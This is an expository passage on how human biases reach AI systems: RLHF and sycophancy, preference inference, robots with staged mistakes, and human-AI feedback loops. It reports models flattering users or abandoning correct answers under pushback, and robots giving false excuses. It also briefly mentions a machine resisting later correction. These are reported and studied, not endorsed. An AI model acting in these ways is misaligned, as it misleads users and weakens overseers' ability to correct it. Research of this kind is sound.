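Chatbot developers usually ask people to compare answers and then train the model towards the ones they choose. Zhu and colleagues' arithmetic network was trained without such ratings. How much a chatbot picks up the raters' biases depends on how large those biases are and on how developers use the choices in training.

### From choices to a training signal

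Developers first fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score r, to the raters' choices. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number x into a probability. When x is the difference between two options' scores, equal scores give 50% and a difference of 1 gives 73%. For two options, this is the same as Boltzmann rationality with a β of 1. Developers who use it therefore assume that raters choose what they value, apart from random slips.

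The next step is to train the language model to earn high scores. A model trained on scores alone might drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The model maximises

average score − w × drift

where w is the penalty weight. Drift is the average, over the new model's answers, of log(new probability / starting probability). The best solution to this problem is

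new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(r/w)

Suppose raters compare two equally good answers, one of which flatters the user, and pick the flattering one 60% of the time. To reproduce this preference, the flattering answer must score ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 = 0.405 higher than the other. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^4.05, so if the two answers began equally likely, the flattering one ends up about 58 times as likely as the other.

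| Penalty weight | Final odds of flattery | Share of answers that flatter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

With a weight of 1, the model flatters exactly as often as the raters choose flattery, and with a lower weight it flatters more often. The amount of flattery also depends on the starting model. If only 1% of that model's answers were flattering, a weight of 0.1 would raise the share to 37%, not 98%.

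Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs of answers with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which in theory has the same best solution. Others leave the language model unchanged, generate several answers each time and keep the one with the highest score. If half the answers are flattering and all would otherwise score the same, the highest-scoring of six will be flattering 98% of the time. This is true however slightly the raters prefer flattery, because even a tiny difference in scores decides which answer comes first.

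In practice, training usually stops before it reaches the best solution, and answers differ in many ways at once. For example, raters may like a flattering answer less overall because it is wrong.

### When ratings make a model more sycophantic

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a false belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that mild training on scores increases sycophancy if answers that agree with a mistaken user score higher on average than answers that correct the user. If the corrections score higher, the same training makes the model more truthful.

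Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored all of them with public reward models. The replies that agreed scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the rest.

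They also calculate the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the flattery example, subtracting 0.405 would return the odds to even. The correction requires a program that can detect agreement reliably, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

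### What raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, did much of the early work on this subject. They tested five assistants, all now long out of date. When a user objected to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as how truthful or friendly each answer was, and then used the features to predict which answer the raters had chosen. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors, though raters also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. But training on a preference of 56% to 44% is enough to turn even odds into 11 to 1 when the penalty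 for departing from the original model has a weight of 0.1.

Some of the raters' errors may come from ignorance rather than a liking for flattery. In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues showed raters a persuasive defence of a common misconception and a helpful correction. The raters could not look anything up and, as far as the experimenters knew, did not hold the misconception. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise.

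A rater who prefers an agreeable answer may be right, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore checked whether each claim deserved agreement. They used ratings from Anthropic, Chatbot Arena (a public website where users vote on answers) and Community Alignment (which has raters in five countries). Many pairs of answers were equally agreeable. In the remaining pairs, raters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in the Anthropic and Chatbot Arena collections and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

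The 59% is close to the 60% in the flattery example, but much of it comes from cases where the user's claim was valid. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable answer won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost in Chatbot Arena, but lost slightly more often than it won in Community Alignment.

One possible reason is that Chatbot Arena's users vote on answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this increases sycophancy, since a rater who shares the user's mistake will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it. The two collections also differ in their instructions and participants, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation.

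Developers can use a language model as the rater instead, but its instructions may introduce a similar bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an automated rater instructed to emphasise values such as empathy and social harmony. The trained model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than one whose rater was instructed to downplay those values. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to have this effect. Values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

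### Sycophancy before the ratings

Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its training on scores began, and that this training increased some forms of sycophancy but not others. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) examined the same question at every stage of training in three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage. The table shows averages for the three models.

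| Behaviour | Base model | After instruction tuning | After training on preferences | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Validates the user or avoids criticism when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was there before training on preferences, which increased it in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose most in a later stage of training, which rewards answers a program can check.

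This is good evidence against the simple account in which human ratings introduce flattery into a model that lacked it, at least for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Raters could still have contributed indirectly, because many of the examples used for instruction tuning were written by larger models that had been trained on preferences. A tendency to agree could have passed from raters to a large model, and through its answers to a small one.

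### A preference for familiar text

Raters may also prefer text that feels familiar, a preference known as typicality bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites a 2025 study that attributes the narrow range of writing that chatbots produce partly to this bias. The flattery calculation applies here too. Suppose a starting model gives the hero of a story one name 60% of the time and another 40%, and raters prefer the more common name 55% of the time. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the common name's share rises to 92%.

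*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes evidence that the narrowing happens at this stage. Instruction tuning preserved variety, while DPO reduced it. For between 40% and 79% of the questions in one test, all the answers given after DPO had the same meaning. The questions were factual, so some of that uniformity may be desirable. Ratings also aren't the only cause of repetition. Other researchers traced one open model's repeated use of lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

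Raters sometimes respond to things that have little to do with an answer's content. According to *compar:IA* (2026), which presents a French government website for comparing chatbots, the opening words of an answer disproportionately affect people's choices, and models can learn this bias. Raters may also mark an answer down because it arrived slowly.

### Prospect theory in the training formula

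In all these cases, the raters' biases enter training by accident. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, put a model of human bias into the same stage on purpose. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each answer instead of a comparison between two. Training maximises the total value of the labelled answers, where

value of a good answer = λ(good) × sigmoid(a × (r − z))

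value of a bad answer = λ(bad) × sigmoid(a × (z − r))

Here r is the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become since training began, and z is the model's average drift from its starting point. The number a sets how quickly the value levels off.

The method copies two features of prospect theory. It values an answer relative to a reference point, z, and each further gain or loss changes that value by less. With a set to 0.1, raising r from z to z + 10 adds 0.23 to the value of a good answer, the next 10 add 0.15, and the 10 after that add 0.07. The method leaves out the way people distort probabilities, because raters never see how likely the model was to give each answer.

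Loss aversion is optional, and the weights λ(good) and λ(bad) are both 1 by default. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving good answers at least as much total weight as bad ones. In one set of tests, they gave bad answers twice the weight of good ones, which is close to classic estimates of human loss aversion. The model's score fell from 53.5 to 47.0 in mathematics and from 52.6 to 30.5 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, while its coding improved slightly.

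The levelling-off mattered more. Replacing the curve with a straight line lowered the reasoning score to 6.1. One explanation is that the curve makes training ignore extreme cases, such as an answer labelled good that the model now gives a very low probability. Some of these labels are wrong. With the default weights, the method also beat DPO in mathematics, by 53.5 to 40.0.

Nothing in the formula should make the trained model loss-averse. The formula's gains and losses are changes in the probability of an answer, and its weights control how strongly good and bad examples affect training. The model's choice on a coin toss for money would depend on what its training examples had taught it about bets. Tests of mathematics and coding can't confirm this. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same answers, one with this method and one with DPO, and offer both the same bets.

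Kahneman-Tversky Optimization is therefore an inductive bias modelled on a human bias, like the word formula in Taniguchi and colleagues' spam filter. The designers built the bias into their model of the person who judges the answers, and the agent itself doesn't necessarily have it.

### One behaviour, many explanations

Using ratings requires an assumption about what they mean. If people choose the more flattering answer 60% of the time, they may value a little flattery, or they may want an honest answer and let the compliment bias their judgment. The Bradley-Terry model builds in the first interpretation. More ratings of the same kind would measure the 60% more precisely but wouldn't show which interpretation is right.

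*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the problem is general. It describes a person as a reward function R and a planner p that turns R into the person's behaviour, p(R). The observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, but not R or p.

Suppose a woman always takes cake when she is standing at a canteen counter, and always chooses salad when she orders a day ahead. At least four explanations fit:

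| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses | Best meal for her at the counter | Best meal to order ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | Cake at the counter, salad when ordering ahead | Always the best option | Cake | Salad |
| Fully anti-rational | Salad at the counter, cake when ordering ahead | Always the worst option | Salad | Cake |
| Indifferent | Nothing in particular | By fixed habit | Either | Either |
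| Tempted | Salad | Well in advance, badly when she sees cake | Salad | Salad |

An observer can build the first three explanations for anyone's behaviour. In the rational explanation, the person earns one point for whatever they do in each situation and none for anything else, and they maximise points. In the anti-rational one, they lose a point for whatever they do, and they minimise points. In the indifferent one, all rewards are zero and the planner produces the same behaviour whatever the rewards are. Such a planner fits any reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule any out.

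Chan and colleagues' observer avoided this problem because the researchers specified which planner it should assume. A robot without that information has no safe choice, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. One might hope that a few goals and biases would explain a person's actions more briefly than a list of those actions.

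But a program can use those same goals and biases to calculate the person's behaviour and then award one point for it. This takes only a few extra lines, so the fully rational explanation is never much longer than the best alternative. The same is true of the indifferent and anti-rational explanations.

The realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. An account of anchoring, for example, would have to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, because a formal proof would need an exact definition of a realistic explanation, and that definition is missing.

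Another part does not depend on the conjecture. Any explanation of a person's behaviour can be reversed, so that the person wants the exact opposite and the planner pursues the opposite of what they want. The two reversals cancel out, leaving the behaviour the same, and they add almost nothing to the length of the program. A preference for short programs is therefore not enough to distinguish a person's goals from their opposites.

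These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right explanation is the shortest. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

### Machines that serve people's mistakes

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn about machines that wrongly interpret people's behavior as rational and so treat their errors as goals. They mention a field experiment with a recommendation system in which people sometimes clicked because they couldn't find what they were looking for. A system that took every click as a sign of interest would become harder to use.

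Their own example is a simulated website that recommends one of 1,000 videos to a user each day and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Each video has five features that matter to the user's preferences, such as genre, and five that exploit irrational habits, such as cliffhangers. The chance that the user finishes a video is

e^(−(distance from preferences)² − (distance from irrational habits)²)

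A video matches the user better when the two distances are smaller. A system with complete information about its users got them to finish 77% of its videos, while a system that always chose the video they would enjoy most got them to finish 46%. Gorman and Armstrong set the benefit of a video at 10 − 100 × (distance from preferences)², and the benefit of doing something else at zero. By this measure, users were better off with the second system, which gave them about +3 a day, compared with about −2.4 for the first.

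These results depend on the chosen numbers. If the formula began with 20 instead of 10, users would get an extra 10 from each video they finished, so they would gain from both systems, about 5.3 a day from the first and 7.6 from the second. If it began with 30, the first system would be slightly better for them, because they would finish more of its videos.

The simulation also compared systems that started with partial knowledge of the user. The one that knew only the user's preferences did the least harm at first, and the one that knew only their irrational habits did the most. Both then learned the rest from what the user watched, and their results converged. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that machines should learn values directly instead of learning people's biases first and working out their values from those. This is awkward for reward inference, because an observer needs to know about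 a bias to correct for it, but the same knowledge would help a machine with other goals exploit the person.

### Deciding what counts as an error

People judge each other's mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions, and suggest giving them to machines. Gorman and Armstrong give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this isn't a good thing.

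If we assume that the woman in the canteen cares about what she eats but not about when she ordered it, we can rule out the first three explanations in the table. Two explanations remain. She may want salad and give in to temptation at the counter, or she may want cake and deny herself too much when she plans ahead.

To choose between these, the observer needs another assumption, for instance that plans made in advance show what people really want. That seems sensible for cake, but less so for a man who plans to work all weekend and visits a sick friend instead. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list of such assumptions would be far too long to write by hand. Developers would have to add them by trial and error, and a powerful machine might resist further changes before the list was finished.

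Assumptions about what counts as an error work best for a narrow task with a clear standard. Someone who subtracts points for agreement with false beliefs assumes that such agreement is an error, and few people would object when the question is factual. It is harder to say how much comfort a grieving user should get before it becomes flattery.

### Asking people to reflect

The woman could also say which meal she wants to be given. Her answer would settle the question for most practical purposes, but it is also behaviour, and an anti-rational person would ask for the opposite of what they want. An observer therefore still has to assume that people's considered answers are more reliable than their other choices.

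Considered answers can also change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who asked people about a puzzle in which people commonly choose between gambles in a way that breaks a rule of rational choice. People disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. In other research, the order of questions affected what people said about their own values, and people overlooked biases in themselves.

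Reflection is therefore most useful where neither hearing both sides nor reordering the questions changes a person's answer. It is less useful where a person lacks the knowledge to judge, like the raters who couldn't look up a difficult misconception. Access to reliable sources would probably help them more than time to think.

### Looking inside

Evidence about how a person makes decisions could distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing as if his is stronger, and she decides to stay in. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that Bob is probably bluffing. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he will win.

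If Alice were a computer program, we could find the answer in her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and stay in if the chance was above 50%. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and stay in if the chance was below 50%. But this works only if the code labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance.

Checking what an internal signal represents is difficult even in a language model, where researchers can read every number. Yang and colleagues looked for a direction in each model's activations that represented agreement with the user. On 20 open-ended questions, adding this direction raised SmolLM3's sycophancy score from 23.0 to 49.5 out of 100, but OLMo 3's only from 27.2 to 28.0. With a human brain, researchers would have to learn which activity represents a goal by comparing brain activity with what people say and do. That comparison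 would already require some assumptions about when people's words and actions show what they want.

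## How people respond to agents made fallible on purpose

Some designers give a machine human failings because they expect people to get on better with it. But people might enjoy talking to a forgetful robot without trusting its memory, and might solve a problem faster with a dull program than with a charming one. Experimenters therefore need to measure separately how much people like an agent, whether they rely on it only when they should, and how well they perform tasks with its help.

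### Robots that forget names and make excuses

Biswas and Murray's *The Effects of Cognitive Biases and Imperfectness in Long-term Robot-Human Interactions* (2017) describes experiments with ERWIN, a robot head that can move its eyebrows and jaw. Thirty people talked to it three times, at least a week apart. At the first meeting, the robot asked for their names, hobbies and favourite things. It repeated these details correctly at one of the later meetings and got them wrong at the other, a kind of memory error psychologists call misattribution. For example, it might greet a visitor as Dave, insist that he had given that name last time, and then suggest that it must have met someone who looked like him.

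The researchers also tested MyKeepon, a small dancing robot. They wanted to imitate the empathy gap, people's difficulty imagining how strong a feeling is when they aren't having it. The ordinary version jumped as many times as the person clapped. The biased version jumped too often or too rarely, acted overjoyed or very sad about the result, and sometimes stopped responding.

In *Can Cognitive biases in Robots make more 'Likeable' Human-Robot Interactions*, Biswas and Murray then used MARC, a life-size humanoid robot. Thirty people talked to an ordinary version and three biased ones. One biased version showed the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of unskilled people to overrate their ability, so it bragged about things it knew nothing about.

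The table shows average total ratings. The questionnaires differed between robots, so only the two numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Robot and bias | People analysed | Biased version | Ordinary version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERWIN, misattribution | 30 | 87.9 | 47.7 |
| MyKeepon, empathy gap | 28 | 55.4 | 52.4 |
| MARC, misattribution | 30 | 47.4 | 37.3 |
| MARC, empathy gap | 30 | 42.4 | 37.3 |
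| MARC, Dunning-Kruger effect | 30 | 47.0 | 37.3 |

People preferred the biased version every time, but by very different amounts. On a scale from 1 to 10, the difference was about 3.7 points per question for ERWIN and only 0.2 for MyKeepon. This suggests that people liked particular performances rather than fallibility in general. ERWIN's questionnaire also included a question about how often the robot had made people chuckle, which favours a robot with a running joke about names.

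People may have preferred the biased versions of MARC simply because they talked more. The ordinary robot usually answered "Okay" or "That is great" and changed the subject, while the biased versions gave opinions and let the conversation continue. To rule out this explanation, the researchers would have needed a version that talked as much as the biased ones but remembered everything correctly.

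MARC also played rock-paper-scissors. Fifteen people met an ordinary version three times, and another 15 met a version with a self-serving bias three times. When the ordinary version lost, it said "You win". When the biased version lost, it said that it hadn't been ready or accused the player of cheating. Ratings were similar at the first meeting, 21.8 for the ordinary version and 23.3 for the biased one, but fell to 14.8 and 20.3 at later meetings. The excuses may have kept the game interesting after the novelty of playing against a robot wore off, but the biased version again said more, which could also explain the difference.

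### Robots that break down

Other experimenters stage faults that have little to do with human psychology. In *To err is robot* (2017), Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues had 45 people answer questions from a small humanoid robot and follow its instructions for building with LEGO. For 21 of them, the robot made eight mistakes, including interrupting them, getting stuck repeating the word "yellow", failing to grasp an object, and telling them to throw three blocks on the floor.

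People rated the faulty robot 4.30 out of 5 for likability on average, and the faultless one 3.93. The researchers had expected this because of the pratfall effect, in which capable people become more attractive after a blunder, supposedly because they seem more human. But the faulty robot scored lower for human-likeness (1.97 compared with 2.33), although that difference could be chance, and about the same for intelligence. The likability result is also uncertain, because if the faults had no effect and the three ratings were independent, at least one would still differ this clearly about 13% of the time.

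None of these mistakes had consequences for the participants. Mirnig and colleagues also describe two online surveys in which people rated robots poorly after reading about how they failed at a task for someone. In one of the surveys, an apology made people like the robot more. *Can empathy affect the attribution of mental states to robots?* (2023) describes an experiment in which a robot expressed empathy that didn't fit the situation. This mismatch may make people distrust the robot. So a robot that is comically upset about a game might annoy someone who has just had bad news.

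### Losing confidence in an algorithm

The best-known experiments on trust after a mistake used a statistical formula instead of a robot. The formula in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) made ordinary forecasting errors, with none added on purpose. In the first of five studies, 361 people estimated how well business students had done compared with their classmates, using information from the students' applications. Some first saw 15 of the formula's forecasts with the true results, some made their own forecasts and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the formula's estimates or their own for ten more students.

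The formula was the better choice. People's own forecasts were wrong by 26.7 percentiles on average and the formula's by 23.1. Yet people who had seen the formula at work were less likely to choose it, including those who had seen it do better than they did. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, shows why:

| What people had seen | Confidence in the formula | Confidence in themselves |
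|---|---|---|
| Neither forecast | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The formula's | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

People lost confidence in the formula after seeing its mistakes, but seeing their own larger mistakes did not reliably change their confidence in themselves. Those who were equally confident in both usually chose themselves.

Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when people ranked US states by airline passengers, where human errors were nearly twice as large as the formula's. It also appeared when people chose between the formula and a stranger's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgment can't be the whole explanation. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same researchers, reports that people are more willing to use an imperfect formula if they can change its forecasts, even slightly.

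### From too little trust to too much

Later research has made algorithm aversion look less general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far people moved towards a piece of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In six experiments, people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The weight is the fraction of the distance from their first guess to the advice that they moved, so someone who first guesses 40, is advised 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. This finding is compatible with the earlier results, since people who had not seen the business-school formula make mistakes had more confidence in it than in themselves.

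*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades. The average aversion to AI was small (Cohen's d = −0.21) and close to zero in the most recent years. It was strongest for robots and other AI with a body. MIT Sloan describes a separate analysis of more than 160 studies, in which people preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than a human and the task did not call for personal treatment. In an experiment reported in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), people judging answers to economic questions did not systematically favour the human ones.

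With language models, the problem can be too much trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people relied heavily on a model's advice from the start, at a rate of 83% in one experiment. When they learned the correct answers, they adjusted their reliance to how good the advice had been. But reliance fell to about chance level (21%) only when people were already very confident in their own answer and feedback also showed that the model was consistently unhelpful.

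The same study found no such adjustment with human advisers. Human advisers who were consistently helpful were less persuasive than a language model that gave both good and bad advice. So the greater patience people showed with human mistakes in the 2015 experiments doesn't extend to every kind of advice.

People's opinion of a machine may also differ from how they act toward it, so a questionnaire about trust can't replace a record of their decisions. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), a home robot behaved either correctly or faultily and made unusual requests. According to Mirnig and colleagues, people rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy, but its faults did not affect how they performed the task. Mirnig and colleagues also describe a simulated emergency in which people thought worse of a guide robot after its first error but were no less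 likely to follow it the next time.

### Why one mistake can have opposite effects

A mistake can make a robot more entertaining and also provide evidence about its accuracy. How strong that evidence is depends on what people expected. Suppose you are 90% sure that a program is excellent and makes mistakes 1% of the time, and otherwise think it is mediocre and makes them 30% of the time. After one mistake, Bayes' rule gives

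P(excellent | mistake) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 23%

If you are 90% sure that a colleague is good, but expect even good colleagues to be wrong 20% of the time, you should still be 86% sure after one mistake. Losing confidence in the program faster can therefore be reasonable. But this doesn't justify choosing the colleague if the program has made smaller errors on the same 15 cases.

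A staged mistake gives users misleading evidence about a robot's reliability. If an operator makes the robot ERWIN forget a name, that doesn't show whether it would remind someone to take their medicine. A user might like the robot more but stop using its reminders, and so lose a useful tool. Someone who learns to laugh off its mistakes might also ignore a real fault. To help people judge when to rely on a machine for a task, designers would have to show them a fair sample of its real errors in that task.

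### Do people achieve more with a fallible partner?

Mirnig and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Ragni and others in which people competed against a robot in reasoning and memory tasks. People enjoyed it more when the robot made mistakes, but they performed worse. In another experiment, people found a robot more likable when its gestures didn't match its words, but again they performed worse.

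However, errors can help a group that is stuck. In 2017, Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis reported a study of about 4,000 people in groups of 20 connected players. Each player chose one of three colours and could see only their neighbours' choices. The group won if no two neighbours had the same colour. In some groups, three of the players were simple bots that usually chose the colour that clashed with the fewest neighbours but sometimes chose at random.

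A smaller version with two colours shows why randomness can help. Four players stand in a line and have chosen red, blue, blue and red. The second and third players clash, but no player can reduce the number of clashes by changing colour alone. If the first player switches to blue by mistake, there are two clashes instead of one. The second player can then remove both by switching to red, and the group wins.

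When the bots chose at random 10% of the time and had central positions in the network, the median time to a solution fell by 55.6%. The bots also changed how people played with one another, so the benefit spread beyond the bots' neighbours.

This noise has no consistent direction, so it isn't a human bias. A bot with status quo bias would tend to keep its colour, which could prolong the deadlock. The result supports adding a little randomness to agents in coordination problems, but it isn't evidence that human biases would help.

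### Partners that expect mistakes

In other tasks, a good partner needs to allow for human errors without making them itself. Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this in 2019 with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks make and serve onion soup in a cramped kitchen for a shared score. Programs trained only with copies of themselves did very well with those copies but much worse with people, who played differently.

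The researchers then trained a model to imitate recorded human players and used it as the practice partner for a new program. The new program generally scored higher with real people than programs that had practised with copies of themselves. It was rewarded for the joint score, not for imitating its partner, so it learned to work around the partner's habits.

An agent may not need human data to learn to play well with people. In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues trained a program with many artificial partners, including copies of those partners saved early in their training, when they still played badly. The program scored higher with people than one trained with an imitation of human players, and people preferred playing with it. Practicing with partners of varied skill apparently helped more than practicing with one imperfect model of a person.

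People who play chess against a program may want it to make human mistakes. In 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues tested Allie, a program trained on human games, against online players. Allie and its opponents differed in strength by an average of only 49 rating points, so the games were well matched. This result doesn't show that people learn more from such an opponent than from a teacher who never blunders.

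### Does understanding a bias require having it?

Gulati and colleagues argue that AI should model, understand and possibly copy human biases. They point out that casinos, addictive apps and advertisers already use these biases to manipulate people, and want designers to use the same knowledge for collaboration. They select 20 biases and group them by whether they occur when people receive information, interpret it, value things, remember them or make decisions.

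Many of their suggestions require a machine to recognise a human bias but not to share it. An assistant could warn someone who expects a run of losses to end in a win (the gambler's fallacy). It could also put the most important points of an explanation at the start and end, because people remember the middle less well.

Some of Gulati and colleagues' other suggestions blur the distinction between using a bias as a tactic and having it. They ask whether people would trust a system more if it recommended small changes, since people tend to prefer things as they are. A system could do this as a tactic even after identifying a larger change as better, whereas a system that shared the bias might never evaluate the larger change. The tactic also carries a risk, because a user who trusts the system for its caution may not realise that it is withholding better advice.

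The case for copying a bias is stronger when the bias itself is useful, as in a spam filter that learns from few emails, a simulated participant in a psychology study or a chess opponent. For companions and advisers, Gulati and colleagues mostly raise questions for future experiments, noting that research on human-like machines has concentrated on physical features. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi likewise say it is still unclear whether human-like thinking has the same benefits as a human-like appearance, and warn that imitating human fallibility can make a machine seem untrustworthy.

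In the Overcooked experiments, programs worked better with people after learning about imperfect partners, without being made imperfect on purpose. This suggests that agents don't generally need to copy human failings. But the experiments measured scores in a short game, so a few human failings might still make someone more willing to use a home robot for years.

### Staged mistakes and honesty

A machine can have limited ability without deceiving anyone. A chess player who chooses an opponent's rating knows that the program could play better. But when a robot says it wasn't ready, the statement is false and the player may believe it. Some of MARC's opponents at first believed its excuses.

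Participants found MARC's excuses entertaining once the robot had repeated them often enough. This suggests that people can enjoy an act after seeing through it, at least in a game with nothing at stake. But much of the appeal seems to have been surprise that a machine could forget or argue. One participant remarked that MARC had a memory chip and still forgot their name. A warning in advance could spoil that surprise.

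Experiments that explain the deception only at the end don't show how much people like a robot once they know its errors were deliberate. Mirnig and colleagues, for example, told participants the purpose of the study after they had rated the robot. Researchers could tell one group beforehand, another afterwards and a third halfway through a series of meetings, then compare the groups' ratings of the robot and their willingness to rely on it.

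Designers have good reason to disclose staged faults, even if doing so makes a robot less popular. If a companion robot pretends to forget what someone said about their health, that person may conclude that the information is gone when the robot still has it stored. A person with failing memory may believe a robot that insists they gave a different name last week. A notice that the robot "sometimes makes mistakes" would not prevent either misunderstanding, because users would not learn from it that the mistakes are deliberate.

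## How acquired biases affect the people who use AI

A person who works with a biased program may come to share its bias. If developers then train the next program on that person's judgments, it may learn the bias too. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people that tested most of this cycle.

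### From people to an algorithm and back

Glickman and Sharot showed 50 people 100 groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Sad and happy groups were equally common, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on these 5,000 answers judged 65.3% of a new, balanced set to be more sad. Its bias was about 15 percentage points, compared with about 3 in people.

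The network amplified the bias because people's answers were inconsistent, with only 63% of them correct. When the researchers trained it on the correct answers with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it labeled every group "more sad". If the faces give no clue to the answer, always choosing the more common label produces the fewest errors.

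Next, 50 new people practised alone, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 groups with the network, each time giving their own answer, seeing the network's and choosing whether to change theirs. When the two answers differed, they switched 33% of the time. Their first answers also drifted, from 50.7% "more sad" in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last. Because they gave these answers before seeing the network's, they weren't simply copying it.

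For comparison, the researchers replaced the network with people who had studied the first group's answers. These people answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, about as often as the first group, and their partners did not become reliably more biased. In two other versions of the experiment, the researchers misled participants about whether their partner was an AI or a person.

| Actual partner | Partner as described to participants | Switched after a disagreement | "More sad" in the last block |
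|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 32.7% | 61.4% |
| Network | Person | 16.8% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 54.6% |
| People | Person | 11.3% | No reliable rise (average 51.5%) |

How the partner was described mattered most for whether people changed their answers immediately. The gradual drift depended on both the description and who or what the partner actually was. Glickman and Sharot suggest that a network's bias is easier to learn than a person's because the network's answers are less noisy.

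They found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing such images for 1.5 seconds each. White men's share of the choices rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a group that saw abstract patterns instead, it fell from 28.4% to 27.3%.

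Racial bias can spread in the same way. *BiasLab* (2026) describes a hiring study in which people chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates without AI, but followed a race-biased AI's preferences up to 90% of the time. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) reports that people in such experiments matched a moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the bias only when it was extreme.

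### When a loop settles and when it grows

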